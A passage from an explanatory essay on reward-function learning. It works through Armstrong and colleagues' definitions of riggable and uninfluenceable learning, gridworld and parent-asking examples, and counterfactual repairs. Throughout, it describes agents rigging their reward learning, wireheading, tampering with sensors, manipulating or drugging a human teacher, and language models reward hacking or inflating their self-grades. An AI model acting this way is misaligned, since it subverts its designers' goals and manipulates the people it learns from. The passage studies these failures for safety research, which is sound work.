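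The levers also limit how the robot can be trained. Q-learning, a standard training method, updates its estimate of an action's value using the reward for that step and the estimated value of what follows. When the robot cooks, the reward for that step is ½ − 1/20 = 0.45, because the two reward functions are still equally probable. By the end of the episode, the same step counts for 0.95. Q-learning would record the wrong figure, so the robot has to wait until the episode ends and judge its actions by the final total.

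### Two repairs to the formula

Since the trouble seems to come from rescoring the past, it is tempting to change the value formula. Write R_i for the reward that function R gives at turn i, and h_i for the history up to that turn. The original formula scores a complete history h as

Σ_i Σ_R P(R | h) × R_i

The first repair counts only future turns. If the robot has already taken n turns, the sum runs over i > n, so past reward can't motivate a trip to a lever.

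At the start of the episode, however, every turn is still to come, so the robot makes the same plan as before, worth 0.8. It cooks the pizzas and returns to the start. The pizzas are now in the past, so walking to the "cook" lever would take two turns and earn no reward. The mud is still there, and washing it is worth ½ with the "wash" lever set. Washing the mud and pulling the "wash" lever takes three turns in either order. With a penalty of 1/20 per turn, that is worth 0.35, so the robot abandons its original plan and does this instead.

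If the robot washes first, the mud is then in the past too, so it stops, having cooked and washed without touching a lever. The original formula scores this at 0.6. If it pulls the "wash" lever first, it still washes the mud, but the episode ends with "wash" as the correct function. The pizzas then add nothing to the total, which is ½ − 5/20 = 0.25. The formula the robot follows rated these two continuations as equally good.

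A robot that could predict its own changes of plan would do something odder. It would wash the mud first, because once the floor is clean the "wash" lever has nothing to offer it later. Then it would pull the "cook" lever before cooking, since it could predict that it wouldn't make the trip afterwards. This takes seven turns that cost 1/20 and scores 0.65. The robot washes the floor only to stop itself from being drawn to the wrong lever. (Scoring the whole future by the probabilities the agent holds now also produces an agent that departs from its own plans.)

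The second repair keeps every turn in the sum but scores each one by the probabilities at that moment:

Σ_i Σ_R P(R | h_i) × R_i

Each reward is now fixed when the robot earns it, so pulling a lever after cooking doesn't change the reward for cooking. The robot also never abandons a plan, because the inner sum is an ordinary reward function that depends only on what has happened so far.

The robot does score higher by pulling the right lever before each chore. It goes east twice to set "cook", returns, and cooks the pizzas for a full point. Then it goes back through the start to the "wash" lever, returns again, and washes the mud for a full half point before stopping. Each of the nine turns subtracts 1/20, so the total is 1 + ½ − 9/20 = 1.05. Armstrong writes the penalty as 7/20, but nine turns give 9/20. Starting with the "wash" lever and the mud gives the same score.

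The robot gets 1.05, though no plan in this house scores more than 0.95 under any single reward function. It collects 1 from "cook" and 0.5 from "wash", and at most one of them is correct. Its tour scores 0.55 if judged by "cook" throughout and 0.05 if judged by "wash". Cooking and washing without touching a lever scores 0.3 more under either function, so with this repair too, the plan the robot rates highest is worse than an available alternative, whichever function is right.

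### Asking the owner

Armstrong's next version keeps the formula but changes the house. The levers are gone, and the owner is in the square where the "cook" lever was. The owner has already decided on cooking or washing, with equal probability. If the robot enters the square, it learns which, and that reward function gets probability 1. Otherwise each function stays at one half.

The old plan of cooking, walking to the owner and stopping now scores worse than cooking and stopping at once. Half the time the robot hears "cook" and scores 0.8, and half the time it hears "wash" and scores −0.2, for an average of 0.3. Cooking and stopping at once still averages 0.45. The difference of 0.15 is exactly the penalty for the three extra turns, because the walk can't make cooking any more likely to be right on average. The plan's nominal value of 0.3 also equals its true value, which wasn't the case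 with the levers.

If the robot asks first, the answer can change what it does. It walks east twice, hears the answer, walks back and does the chore the owner wants. That takes five turns at 1/20, so it scores 0.75 when the answer is "cook" and 0.25 when it is "wash", and expects

½ × 0.75 + ½ × 0.25 = 0.5

Knowing the answer raises the average value of the chore from 0.5 to 0.75, and the four extra turns subtract 0.2. Asking is therefore better than cooking without asking by 0.05, so the robot now walks to the east end for information it will use.

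*Reward function learning* calls this the robot's optimal policy, but it isn't optimal on these figures. Cooking and washing without asking still takes three turns and has an expected value of 0.6. Armstrong had assumed that a specialised robot would be more effective than one that does both jobs, but nothing in the grid makes this true. If the robot may do only one chore, asking is best. When Armstrong and colleagues reused the layout two years later, they ended the episode as soon as the agent reached either goal, so it couldn't do both.

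With the owner in place, neither repair to the formula is needed. If the robot cooks before asking, step-by-step scoring gives it ½ for the pizzas straight away. Scoring at the end gives it 1 or 0, depending on the owner's answer, which is also ½ on average. Armstrong proves that whenever the learning process is unriggable, the two ways of scoring differ only by a constant that the agent's later actions can't change. For the same reason, past reward has no effect on what the agent does next, and Q-learning works again. Changing how the robot added up its rewards did not help in the lever house because the fault was in the rule for learning.

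A real owner is harder to model. In the discussion under the post, Armstrong says that when an AI asks people about their preferences, it learns something about them, they learn something about themselves, and they form preferences they didn't have before. He thinks designers can't cleanly separate these effects. He considers the last one essential because human preferences are so incomplete, but he also thinks it is how an AI can manipulate people.

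One commenter argued that the separation is easier than that. The part of the system that estimates human values need not forecast how its questions will change people. It could ask whichever question has the most informative answer, and asking has no value if it can already predict the answer. Armstrong replied that this holds only when the system needs the information. If the designers have made "ask a human" an endorsement the system must obtain before an option counts as right, it has a reason to ask even when it knows the answer. The lever robot does this when it walks to the "cook" lever, already knowing which function the lever will give it.

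The two largely agree that the condition to aim for is conservation of expected ethics, but they disagree about whether a system that predicts people well would keep meeting it. In the grid, the owner's mind is safe simply because none of the robot's four moves can change what the owner wants.

### A bot that may send any message

*Rigging is a form of wireheading* shows how easily that protection disappears with the example of a forum bot that gives users the password it is meant to check.

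Suppose 100 people visit the forum, and the administrators have given the password to 10 of them. The bot gets one point for each person it admits with the correct password. In the simplest design, it checks what people type. If 6 of the 10 think to type the password, the bot scores 6.

Now the designers let the bot send one fixed message, "Please enter the password." The other four respond, and the bot scores 10. The message changes the evidence the bot receives, but this is harmless because it only reveals whether each visitor already knew the password, much as walking to the owner's square reveals a fact that was already settled.

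Then the designers let the bot write its own messages. It can now tell all 100 visitors the password, ask for it, and admit everyone, scoring 100 even though 90 of them had no right to enter. All three designs use the same rule for recognising a valid user and the same reward for admitting one. The only change is that the bot can now affect whether a visitor knows the password, which it was supposed to find out. Armstrong and colleagues cite the bot as evidence that a small change to the environment can make a learning process manipulable.

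A reader of the post objected that the password was always a poor measure, because the designers cared about who was authorised but tested only who knew a word. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being good when it becomes a target. The objection is right about the final design but doesn't help in spotting the danger beforehand, because the password identified authorised users well as long as the administrators were its only source. To find the fault, designers have to examine the learning rule together with everything the bot can do, and repeat the check whenever they give it a new ability.

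### Where rigging fits

A later post, *Defining AI wireheading*, from November 2019, defines wireheading broadly enough to include rigging. An agent wireheads if, instead of advancing some goal, it manipulates a narrow channel meant to measure that goal, and the channel no longer measures it. The forum password is such a channel.

The word "narrow" leaves some cases unclear. The post imagines an AI that is asked to raise air pressure and builds a small pressurised dome around every barometer, which is wireheading. If the domes grow until they merge into one around the planet, the AI has raised the air pressure, and there is no obvious size at which the wireheading stopped. The definition also depends on what somebody wanted. In the lever house, only the robot ever touches the levers, so its walk counts as wireheading only if the designers meant the levers to stand for a person's wish.

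*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) uses "wireheading" more narrowly, to mean tampering with the program that computes the reward, or with its output. It uses "feedback tampering" for an agent influencing how people train or update that program, and groups both under "reward function tampering". Rigging falls under feedback tampering on this scheme, and Armstrong and colleagues describe riggability as akin to an incentive for feedback tampering. The narrower usage is useful because it separates tampering that a lock can stop from tampering that it can't, such as talking the owner into choosing "cook".

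*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) describes a chess program that is unsure whether it should try to win or lose. It gives a probability of two thirds to a function that scores a loss at −1, and one third to a function that scores a loss at +1. Both score a neutral position at 0. The program uses the reward it receives as evidence about which function is right, and it can also tamper with the sensor that reports the reward.

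Under the original probabilities, losing has an expected value of ⅔ × (−1) + ⅓ × 1 = −⅓, so the program should avoid it. But suppose it loses on purpose and rigs the sensor to report +1. Only the second function gives +1 for a loss, so the program now assigns that function probability 1 and values the loss at 1. Everitt and Hutter call this indirect wireheading. The program tampers with its sensor, but it gains because the false reading changes its beliefs about the goal.

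Reward hacking is the broadest of these terms, since it also covers agents that don't tamper with the source of reward. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave language models a text version of a small boat race, where the boat earns reward for stepping on arrow tiles around a track. The prompt did not explain the goal. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini ended up repeatedly stepping onto and off one arrow tile, even after noting in its reasoning that it was going back and forth. It averaged 12.7 on a hidden score for progress around the track, compared with 48.4 for Qwen3-235B-Thinking, which completed laps.

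The loop didn't change the reward rule or the evidence about it, so it was neither rigging nor wireheading. It also collected less of the visible reward than completing laps did. GPT-5-mini averaged 9.4, while the model that completed laps averaged 24.1. GPT-5-mini had settled on a small, nearby reward, whereas the lever robot's detour is the highest-scoring plan its formula allows.

Wireheading can also happen without rigging. Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, trained two small language models to do a task and then grade their own answers. In one condition, the grade was the reward. In another, the models still graded themselves, but an outside measure of quality set the reward. On summarising news articles, the models overrated their work by about 0.92 on a scale from 0 to 1 when their grades set the reward. When the grades had no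 effect, they still overrated it by about 0.55, so much of the inflation was ordinary overconfidence. The rest came from tying the reward to the grade, a small change much like the extra message that made the forum bot fail. The models did not have to learn which of several reward functions was correct, so they had no such learning process to rig.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, sorts such behaviour by what the agent exploits, and places manipulating a judge on a different level from tampering with the reward through the environment. A robot that persuades its owner would therefore fall on a different level from one that pulls a lever, although both act to make the same reward function the correct one.

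Africa and Ting argue that the distinction between wireheading and other reward hacking matters because the two need different remedies. Designers can deal with a looping boat by writing a better reward function, such as one that rewards only completed laps. To deal with wireheading, they have to keep the agent from controlling the reward signal. The lever robot needs the second remedy. Its "cook" function rewards cooking and its "wash" function rewards washing, as the designers intended, but the robot could still choose between them however carefully the designers rewrote either one.

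## A child who can choose which parent to ask

The forum bot kept the same rule for recognising users throughout and became manipulable only when its designers let it write its own messages. In Armstrong and colleagues' main example, only the agent's beliefs change, while the rule and the available actions stay the same. These beliefs determine whether the agent learns its reward function or picks it.

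A child is choosing between two careers and asks a parent for advice. The candidate reward functions are R_B, which rewards becoming a banker, and R_D, which rewards becoming a doctor. Banking is the easier way to earn reward, so the child can go on to earn 10 under R_B but only 1 under R_D, whichever parent it asks. Both parents always give a definite answer, and the first answer determines the child's reward function.

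The episode consists of one action and one observation. The child asks the mother (M) or the father (F) and hears "banker" (B) or "doctor" (D), so there are four possible histories: MB, MD, FB and FD. The learning process assigns probability 1 to R_B after MB or FB, and to R_D after MD or FD.

The environment determines what the agent observes after it acts, so here it includes what each parent would say. There are four possible environments. In BB both parents would say "banker", and in DD both would say "doctor". In BD the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", and in DB the reverse. The child doesn't know which environment it is in, so it assigns each a probability.

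### Unriggable and uninfluenceable

At the end of an episode, the agent's probabilities for the candidate functions combine into one expected reward function:

E(h) = Σ_R P(R | h) × R

If each career has probability one half, E is ½R_B + ½R_D, which is itself a reward function. *Probabilities, weights, sums* explains that an agent that will learn nothing more about its reward function can treat each ½ as a probability or as a weight, because it will choose the same actions either way.

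Before the child asks anybody, it can work out what E will be on average if it follows a given policy. A learning process is unriggable if that average is the same under every policy, starting from any point in the episode. With g for the history so far, the condition is that

Σ_h P(h | g, π) × E(h)

doesn't depend on π. This is the condition that Armstrong applied to the cake-or-death agent as "conservation of expected ethics", now written for reward functions in general. *Learning and manipulating learning* calls it by the name it has in the theory of evidence, conservation of expected evidence.

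A process is uninfluenceable if the correct reward function depends on the environment alone. There must be a fixed probability P(R | w) for each reward function R in each environment w, and the agent's probabilities must come only from working out which environment it is in:

P(R | h) = Σ_w P(R | w) × P(w | h)

The agent's actions affect P(w | h), since some questions reveal more than others. They have no effect on P(R | w).

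### One rule, three beliefs

The child's learning process meets both conditions, one of them or neither, depending on what the child believes about its parents.

| What the child believes | Value of asking the mother | Value of asking the father | The learning process |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree (BB and DD, ½ each) | 5.5 | 5.5 | Uninfluenceable |
| The parents answer independently (¼ each) | 5.5 | 5.5 | Unriggable but influenceable |
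| The mother would say "banker", the father "doctor" (BD is certain) | 10 | 1 | Riggable |

If the parents agree, P(R_B | BB) = 1 and P(R_D | DD) = 1. The child can learn which of the two environments it lives in by asking either parent, and the environment determines the career.

If the child already knows that asking its mother leads to R_B and asking its father leads to R_D, it learns nothing by asking. It chooses its career by choosing whom to ask, and it asks its mother because that leads to a reward of 10 instead of 1.

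In the middle case, each parent says "banker" with probability one half, so the expected reward function is ½R_B + ½R_D under both policies and the process is unriggable. It is still influenceable, which can be proved by contradiction. Suppose "banker" had a fixed probability x of being the correct career in BD.

- If the child asks the mother and hears "banker", the environments left are BB and BD, which are equally likely. The learning process now gives R_B probability 1. So the average of P(R_B | BB) and x must be 1, and since no probability exceeds 1, x = 1.
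- If the child asks the father and hears "doctor", the environments left are BD and DD, again equally likely. The learning process gives R_D probability 1, and by the same reasoning R_D is certain in BD, so x = 0.

No x can be both. In BD the career depends on which parent the child asks, so BD alone has no correct career for the child to discover. When the parents agree, BD has probability zero, so the contradiction does not arise.

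In general, the mother says "banker" with probability P(BB) + P(BD), and the father with probability P(BB) + P(DB). The child can gain 9 times the difference, P(BD) − P(DB), by picking the right parent. The process is therefore unriggable exactly when the two kinds of disagreement are equally likely, and uninfluenceable only when neither can happen.

Both properties depend on the agent's beliefs, which may be wrong. A child who mistakenly thinks its parents agree has an uninfluenceable process by the definition. It has no incentive to manipulate the process by choosing one parent over the other, but its career still depends on which one it asks.

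### When only the average is protected

In the middle case, the child gains nothing by choosing between two parents who are equally likely to say "banker", but this can easily change if the child learns more about one parent's answer. In *Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable*, the agent finds one parent's diary before asking. Suppose the mother's diary is equally likely to show that she has an 80% or a 20% chance of saying "banker", while the father's chance stays at 50%. If the diary points to "banker", the child asks the mother, which is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 1 = 8.2. If it points to "doctor", the child asks the father, which is worth 5.5. The average is 6.85, compared with 5.5 without reading the diary.

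Reading the diary raises the average probability of "banker" from 0.5 to 0.65, so a process that was unriggable becomes riggable once the child has a diary to read. When the parents agree, the diary shifts the forecast for both. Asking either parent is then worth 8.2 or 2.8, depending on what the diary says, which averages 5.5, so the child gains nothing by reading it. This is why *Uninfluenceable learning agents* describes an uninfluenceable process as one that is unriggable given any background information about the world.

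Even with no diary, the agent chooses which source to consult based on a small difference in convenience. *Reward function learning* shows this by adding an infant to the house where the cooking-or-washing robot asks its owner for instructions. The adult is still two squares east of the start. The infant is one square west, where the "wash" lever used to be, and replies "cook" or "wash" at random. The robot accepts the first answer it gets. Each person is equally likely to give either answer, so the process is unriggable.

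With the earlier rewards, and assuming the robot may do only one chore, its best plan is to ask the infant. It walks west, comes back and does the chore, which takes three turns, with 1/20 deducted for each. It scores 0.85 if the infant says "cook" and 0.35 if the infant says "wash", for an average of 0.6. Asking the adult takes two more turns and averages 0.5. But the infant's reply matches the adult's wish only half the time. Measured by what the adult wants, asking the infant is worth 0.225, half the 0.45 that the robot would score by cooking without asking anybody.

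The chess player does more damage if it swaps its two reward functions before the coin toss but doesn't swap the side it will play, because it then has the wrong goal every time. R_white gives a point if white wins, and R_black = 1 − R_white, so every game gives a point under exactly one of them. Without the swap, the agent plays white with R_white if the coin lands heads, and black with R_black if it lands tails.

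Each function has probability one half with or without the swap, so the expected reward function before the toss is ½R_white + ½(1 − R_white), which equals half a point whatever the result of the game. The swap doesn't change this function, but it can change the agent's value. Suppose the agent wins half the games it tries to win and loses 95% of those it tries to lose. The swap then raises its nominal value from 0.5 to 0.95. If the designers wanted a program that wins, its true value falls from 0.5 to 0.05.

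The swap changes which goal goes with which side. An honest agent has R_white when it plays white, while one that has swapped has R_black. The condition for an unriggable process concerns only how often each goal comes up, so the swap doesn't violate it. It does violate the stricter condition, because it leads to the same contradiction as with the parents. If the coin is going to land heads, the correct reward function would have to be R_white for an agent that leaves things alone and R_black for one that swaps.

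### How the two properties are related

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. An agent can choose how much to find out about its environment, but it can't expect its findings to favour one environment over another. If the correct reward function depends on the environment alone, the agent can't expect to push that in either direction either. In symbols,

Σ_h P(h | g, π) × P(R | h) = Σ_h P(h | g, π) × Σ_w P(R | w) × P(w | h) = Σ_w P(R | w) × P(w | g)

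The first step substitutes the definition of an uninfluenceable process. The second uses the fact that the probability of an environment, averaged over everything the agent might observe, equals its current probability. The last expression does not contain the policy π, so the average is the same whatever the agent does.

In an unriggable process, the expected reward function doesn't depend on the agent's policy, so it is well defined partway through an episode as well as at the end. Whatever the agent does next, the average of this expectation over its next observation equals the current expectation, so the sequence of expectations is a martingale. A child who knows that its parents disagree has no expectation that is independent of its policy. Before it asks, the probability that it should be a banker is 1 if it is going to ask its mother and 0 if it is going to ask its father.

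The converse is false as it stands, since the child with independent parents has an unriggable process that is influenceable. Armstrong and colleagues proved a partial version. For every unriggable process there is an uninfluenceable one, possibly over a different set of environments, with two features:

- Its environments produce each observation with the same probability, after any history and action.
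- It gives the same expected reward function E(h) after every complete history h.

Because the expected reward functions match, the two processes give every policy the same value, so the same policies are best under both. The set of all deterministic environments, in which the agent's actions determine every observation, is always large enough for the theorem.

*Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* illustrates the theorem with a ghost that has an opinion about the child's career. Once the child has decided which parent to ask, the ghost possesses that parent and gives its own answer. There are now only two environments, one where the ghost favours "banker" and one where it favours "doctor". If each has probability one half, the child hears "banker" half the time from either parent, just as it does when the parents answer independently. But now the child is discovering a fact, the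 ghost's opinion, so the process is uninfluenceable. The process stays uninfluenceable if the child finds a diary, provided that the diary is the ghost's. The example would work equally well without a ghost if the parents had agreed on an answer beforehand.

One child asking one question can't tell the haunted house from the ordinary one, but two siblings could if they asked different parents and compared answers. Their answers would differ half the time if the parents were independent, and never in the haunted house. *Counterfactual equivalence for POMDPs, and underlying deterministic environments* (Armstrong, 2018) formalizes this distinction. It defines two environments as equivalent if one agent can't tell them apart, and as counterfactually equivalent if several agents sharing an environment can't either. The haunted house is equivalent to the ordinary one, but not counterfactually equivalent.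 Designers care whether the agent would have ended up with the same goal if it had asked somebody else, which is what the siblings would find out.

Armstrong and colleagues also give a version without a ghost. It keeps the four original environments and assigns each a single reward function:

| Environment | Reward function | Its value |
|---|---|---|
| BB | 1.5R_B − 0.5R_D | 14.5 |
| BD | 0.5R_B + 0.5R_D | 5.5 |
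| DB | 0.5R_B + 0.5R_D | 5.5 |
| DD | 1.5R_D − 0.5R_B | −3.5 |

If a child hears "banker" from its mother, it is equally likely to be in BB or BD, and the average of 14.5 and 5.5 is 10. If it hears "doctor", it is equally likely to be in DB or DD, and the average of 5.5 and −3.5 is 1. These are the original pay-offs, so the child behaves as before. The negative weights are allowed because an expectation uses probabilities as weights, and a weight can be negative or more than 1. But no parent in the story wants the child to have one and a half times the banker's reward minus half the doctor's.

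The theorem works because there are usually so many environments and reward functions to choose from. With two actions and two possible observations, an episode of two turns has 16 possible histories and 64 deterministic environments. With three turns there are 64 histories and 16,384 environments, and each environment can have any reward function that gives the right averages. *Learning and manipulating learning* adds that the set of environments may have to include "impossible" ones. Designers who have shown that a process is unriggable therefore know that the agent will behave as if it were discovering a fact, but not that the fact is real or that it is the one they had in mind.

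### Paying to hear the better answer

Riggable processes have a worse defect in that they can lead an agent to act against every candidate reward function at once. The cooking-and-washing robot did this when it walked to a lever and ended up worse off under both of its candidates. Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty.

The example of the child who knows that the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor" can illustrate this. Suppose that asking the mother now carries a penalty of 1 under both reward functions.

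| The child asks | Reward under R_B | Reward under R_D | Function it ends up with | Nominal value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The mother | 9 | 0 | R_B | 9 |
| The father | 10 | 1 | R_D | 1 |

Asking the father scores one point more than asking the mother, whichever career is correct. The child still asks the mother, because her answer leads to the 10-point career. After the one-point penalty for asking her, the child gets 9 points, compared with 1 for asking the father. It would ask her under any penalty below 9 points.

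The child with independent parents never does this. It expects 5.5 from the father and 4.5 from the mother, so it asks the father. Armstrong and colleagues proved that the same holds for every unriggable process, because any two policies lead to the same mixture of reward functions on average. If one policy is certain to do better on every function in the mixture, it also does better on the mixture, so an agent maximising its nominal value will choose it.

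Their main theorem is that a process is riggable if and only if there is some relabelling of its reward functions under which the agent's best policy sacrifices reward with certainty. A relabelling σ replaces each candidate reward function with another, so that a blend of old functions becomes the same blend of the corresponding new ones. For any history, the new process gives σ(R) the probability that the old one gave R.

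The proof builds the bad relabelling directly. For the child whose parents disagree, it amounts to this:

| The child asks | Reward under the new R_B | Reward under the new R_D | Nominal value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mother, and gets R_B | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| The father, and gets R_D | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Both new functions give one point less for asking the mother, but they differ enough that the child still asks her. The general proof uses the same numbers. It finds the last time in an episode when two actions lead to different expected reward functions, then makes every candidate reward function give one point less after one of those actions while ensuring that the agent prefers that action.

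The theorem shows that no riggable learning rule is safe for all possible rewards, but a riggable agent won't always throw reward away. In the original example, with no penalty, the child asks the mother and loses nothing under either function. Whether an agent makes a pointless sacrifice depends on its rewards, and designers usually let an agent learn its reward function because they can't write those rewards down in advance.

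### Two children who behave alike

Since the agent maximises a single combined reward function, designers might hope to examine that function for signs of rigging. Armstrong and colleagues point out in a footnote that this can't work. The combined function is the inner sum in the formula for a policy's value:

C(h) = Σ_R P(R | h) × R(h)

For the original child, C is 10 after hearing "banker" and 1 after hearing "doctor", whichever parent spoke. Suppose a second child cares only about which word it hears from a parent. Its fixed reward function gives 10 for "banker" and 1 for "doctor". Its learning process is uninfluenceable because it assigns that function probability 1 whatever happens. The two children have the same combined function, so if both know that the mother would say "banker", both ask her.

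The same trick works for any riggable process. An agent given the process's combined function as a fixed goal behaves exactly like the original agent and passes both tests. So you can't tell from the combined function or an agent's behaviour whether the agent is rigging its learning process.

The missing information is in the rewards for histories that didn't happen. In the example with the 1-point penalty, C contains the 9 and the 1, which the child can receive. To recognise the sacrifice, you also need the 10 that R_B would have given for asking the father and the 0 that R_D would have given for asking the mother. C leaves these out because the child never has R_B after asking its father or R_D after asking its mother. This is why Armstrong and colleagues define their tests on the learning process rather than on the agent's reward function or behaviour.

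### Reliable learning from the wrong source

An uninfluenceable process guarantees that the agent can't change what it is learning, but what it learns may still not be worth learning. Armstrong warned of this in *Reward function learning* and gave several uninfluenceable rules that are useless or harmful. The house with the infant allows a comparison, again assuming that the robot may do only one chore. The true worth of the robot's work is its worth to the adult.

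| Learning rule | Uninfluenceable? | Nominal value | True worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the first answer, from the infant or the adult | No | 0.60 | 0.225 |
| Follow the infant | Yes | 0.60 | 0.225 |
| Follow the adult | Yes | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Do the opposite of what the adult says | Yes | 0.50 | −0.25 |
| Always treat "cook" as correct | Yes | 0.95 | 0.45 |

When the rule is to follow the infant, the robot's answer depends only on what the infant is going to say, which the robot can't change. The robot still behaves as it does under the influenceable rule, and the adult loses just as much. A rule of doing the opposite of what the adult says depends on the environment just as obeying does. Under it, the robot asks, listens and then does the unwanted chore, scoring −0.25 every time. A rule that never learns anything can't be influenced either. The robot's own assessment agrees with the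 adult's only under the rule that follows the adult, and the definition doesn't single out that rule.

In the discussion under *Learning and manipulating learning*, the researcher Koen Holtman describes a reward function that measures how much the human teacher smiles over the whole episode, and a learning process that gives this function probability 1 after every history. The agent can't affect which reward function it gets, so the process is both unriggable and uninfluenceable. Yet the agent has a strong reason to give the teacher a drug that causes smiling. Holtman accepts that learning a reward function with a human in the loop has the pitfalls the paper describes. He may still want an agent to have the property, but he considers this mathematical route "most likely a dead end".

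Holtman and Armstrong agree on the facts. Armstrong's warning includes a constant rule as an example, and the smile-loving agent follows one. They disagree about how much this counts against the approach. In its defence, drugging the teacher is reward hacking, which a better account of what to reward would prevent, whereas rewriting R_B or R_D would not stop a child from picking the parent it prefers. The two failures need separate remedies, and a test for one may not detect the other.

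Still, Holtman's example matters because designers want an uninfluenceable process largely so that the agent will leave the teacher alone. Such a process stops the agent from influencing the answer to "which reward function is correct?", and it protects the teacher only as the source of that answer. If the correct function rewards something about the teacher, such as a smile or a kind word, the agent again has a reason to manipulate the teacher. Similarly, the second child's fixed goal is to hear "banker", which gives it every reason to pressure its parents, yet it passes the test for uninfluenceability.

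Holtman tentatively proposes modelling the teacher's state of mind separately from the rest of the environment, then removing the agent's incentive to change it. Work on reward tampering by Everitt, Hutter and colleagues already divides what the agent observes into data, which inform it about the reward function, and states, which the reward function scores. Armstrong showed that their framework translates into his own, with the user's true reward function becoming part of the environment. The translation preserves all the probabilities but loses the boundary Holtman wants to keep, between the user's wishes and everything else. Even with that boundary, designers could mistakenly count smiles among the states that earn reward.

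Holtman also objects to starting the analysis with the agent's learning process. The two properties constrain that process given the agent's beliefs, but Holtman would look first for constraints on the actual environment, such as what the agent can reach. If the agent's actions clearly can affect which reward function it gets, a learning process that assumes they can't relies on a strange picture of the world, which might make the agent unsafe or very inefficient. The child who wrongly believes that its parents agree is a mild example.

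The property is also hard to obtain. If designers want the child to follow the mother, whatever the father says, they have to define "mother" and "asking" well enough to rule out a recording of her voice or a leading question. Armstrong and colleagues connect this to the symbol grounding problem, the difficulty of tying a program's symbols to the things they stand for. They also say that a learning process which people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. Designers who insist on an uninfluenceable process therefore have to get most of it right before they switch the agent on, and they give up much of the chance to correct it afterwards. Armstrong and colleagues suggest looking for compromises that are "almost unriggable" but easier to specify and change.

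## Following what the human would have said

A child whose parents disagree about its career can choose the career by choosing which parent to ask, because the learning rule depends on whom the child actually asks. Armstrong and colleagues describe a way to repair any rule of this kind. The designers choose a default policy, a fixed and harmless way of behaving, and the agent works out which reward function the rule would have selected if the agent had followed that policy. The agent then maximises that function by any means.

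### Three envelopes

Suppose a designer tells an agent to maximise the reward function in a certain envelope. Armstrong and colleagues compare three versions of this instruction.

In the first case, somebody wrote down the reward function an hour ago and put it in an envelope. The agent can open the envelope or question the writer, but it can't change the function, so the learning process is uninfluenceable.

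In the second case, someone will write the reward function an hour from now. Before then, the agent can write one that is easy to score well on, so the process is highly riggable.

In the third case, the agent must maximise the function that somebody would have written in an hour's time if the designer had never switched the agent on. The agent can still write its own message, but it learns nothing about what that person would have written by finding its own message in the envelope. It would learn more from the person's diary, or from what they put in last week's envelope. This process is also uninfluenceable, although this time no envelope contains the answer.

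### How the construction works

An uninfluenceable process needs a fixed P(R | w) for each environment w. The construction supplies it from the old rule P(R | h) and a default policy π₀:

P₀(R | w) = Σ_h P(h | π₀, w) × P(R | h)

The designers imagine the agent following the default policy in environment w, look up what the old rule gives for each history that could result, and average. The agent then learns by working out which environment it is in:

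P₀(R | h) = Σ_w P₀(R | w) × P(w | h)

The histories in the first formula are imaginary, while the second uses the agent's real history, but only as evidence about its environment. The agent's actions don't appear in P₀(R | w), so they can't change what it is trying to learn.

In the child example, suppose the default policy is to ask the mother. The correct function is then R_B in BB and BD, where she would say "banker", and R_D in DB and DD. Suppose the child asks its father instead and hears "banker". Under the old rule, it becomes a banker. Under the new rule, the father's answer matters only as evidence of what the mother would have said. His answer rules out BD and DD. If the parents answer independently, BB and DB are equally likely, so the probability of R_B stays at one half. If the parents always agree, only BB is left and R_B is certain.

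The default policy may also involve chance. If the default child tosses a coin to decide which parent to ask, the correct function in BD is an even blend of R_B and R_D. The blend may not be what anybody wants, but it is a definite answer, whereas the old rule had no consistent function for BD when the parents were independent.

### The switch again

For the tidy-or-cook robot, let the default be to stand idle and leave the switch to the human. The robot then has to find out what the human would choose if it stayed out of the way. When the human is an hour late, its options look like this:

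| What the robot does | Nominal value, old rule | Nominal value, counterfactual rule | True worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooks for an hour, then obeys | 7.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Sets the switch by a coin toss and does that job | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Sets the switch to "cook" and cooks | 12 | 6 | 6 |

The robot no longer learns anything by setting the switch, so four hours of cooking are worth ½ × 12 = 6 to both the robot and the human. The two right-hand columns agree because this default policy lets the human choose without interference, and true worth is defined by that same choice.

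The note on the fridge, which had no effect under the old rule, is now evidence that the human would have chosen "tidy". Cooking is then worth nothing, so the robot gains nothing by hiding the switch and can start tidying before the human arrives.

Armstrong and colleagues also describe a weaker, purely algebraic repair. After each action, it adds a correction to the learned reward function so that the average is always what it would have been under the default policy. If the default is to let the human choose, a robot that sets the switch to "cook" ends up with an even blend of the two functions and again scores 6. But a coin toss doesn't change the average, so there is no correction, and the robot still prefers the toss, which scores 8, to honest work, which scores 7.5. The repair makes the process unriggable but not uninfluenceable. It can also produce functions that nobody intended. If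 the designers carelessly made "set the switch to 'cook'" the default, the robot would get an even blend when the human chose "tidy", and one and a half times the cooking reward minus half the tidying reward when the human chose "cook".

### The parents on a grid

Armstrong and colleagues tried the counterfactual rule on the child's problem, set on a 4-by-3 grid. The father is one square west of the start and the mother two squares east. There is money to the north and a stethoscope to the south. Reaching the money earns 10 under R_B, reaching the stethoscope earns 1 under R_D, and each turn subtracts 0.1 under both. An episode ends when the agent reaches either goal or walks into a wall.

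The standard agent follows the old rule, so the first parent it visits determines its reward function, and until then each function has probability one half. The counterfactual agent's default policy is to move east three times, which would take it to the mother and then into the wall. Its correct reward function is therefore whatever the mother would say. Armstrong and colleagues use her answer to define the true reward of both agents.

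Both agents learn by Q-learning, using a table with one running estimate for each move in each state. The grid has twelve squares and an agent can hold three beliefs (certain of R_B, certain of R_D, or evenly split), so there are 36 states. The agents explore 10% of the time, and Armstrong and colleagues ran the training 1,000 times for each setup. Q-learning failed for the robot with the levers, but it works on this grid because the two reward functions differ only on the last move, when the agent's beliefs have stopped changing.

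| What the agent knows about the parents | Standard agent | Nominal | True | Counterfactual agent | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother would say "banker", father "doctor" | Visits the mother, takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | Takes the money | 9.9 |
| Both would say "doctor" | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | Takes the stethoscope | 0.9 |
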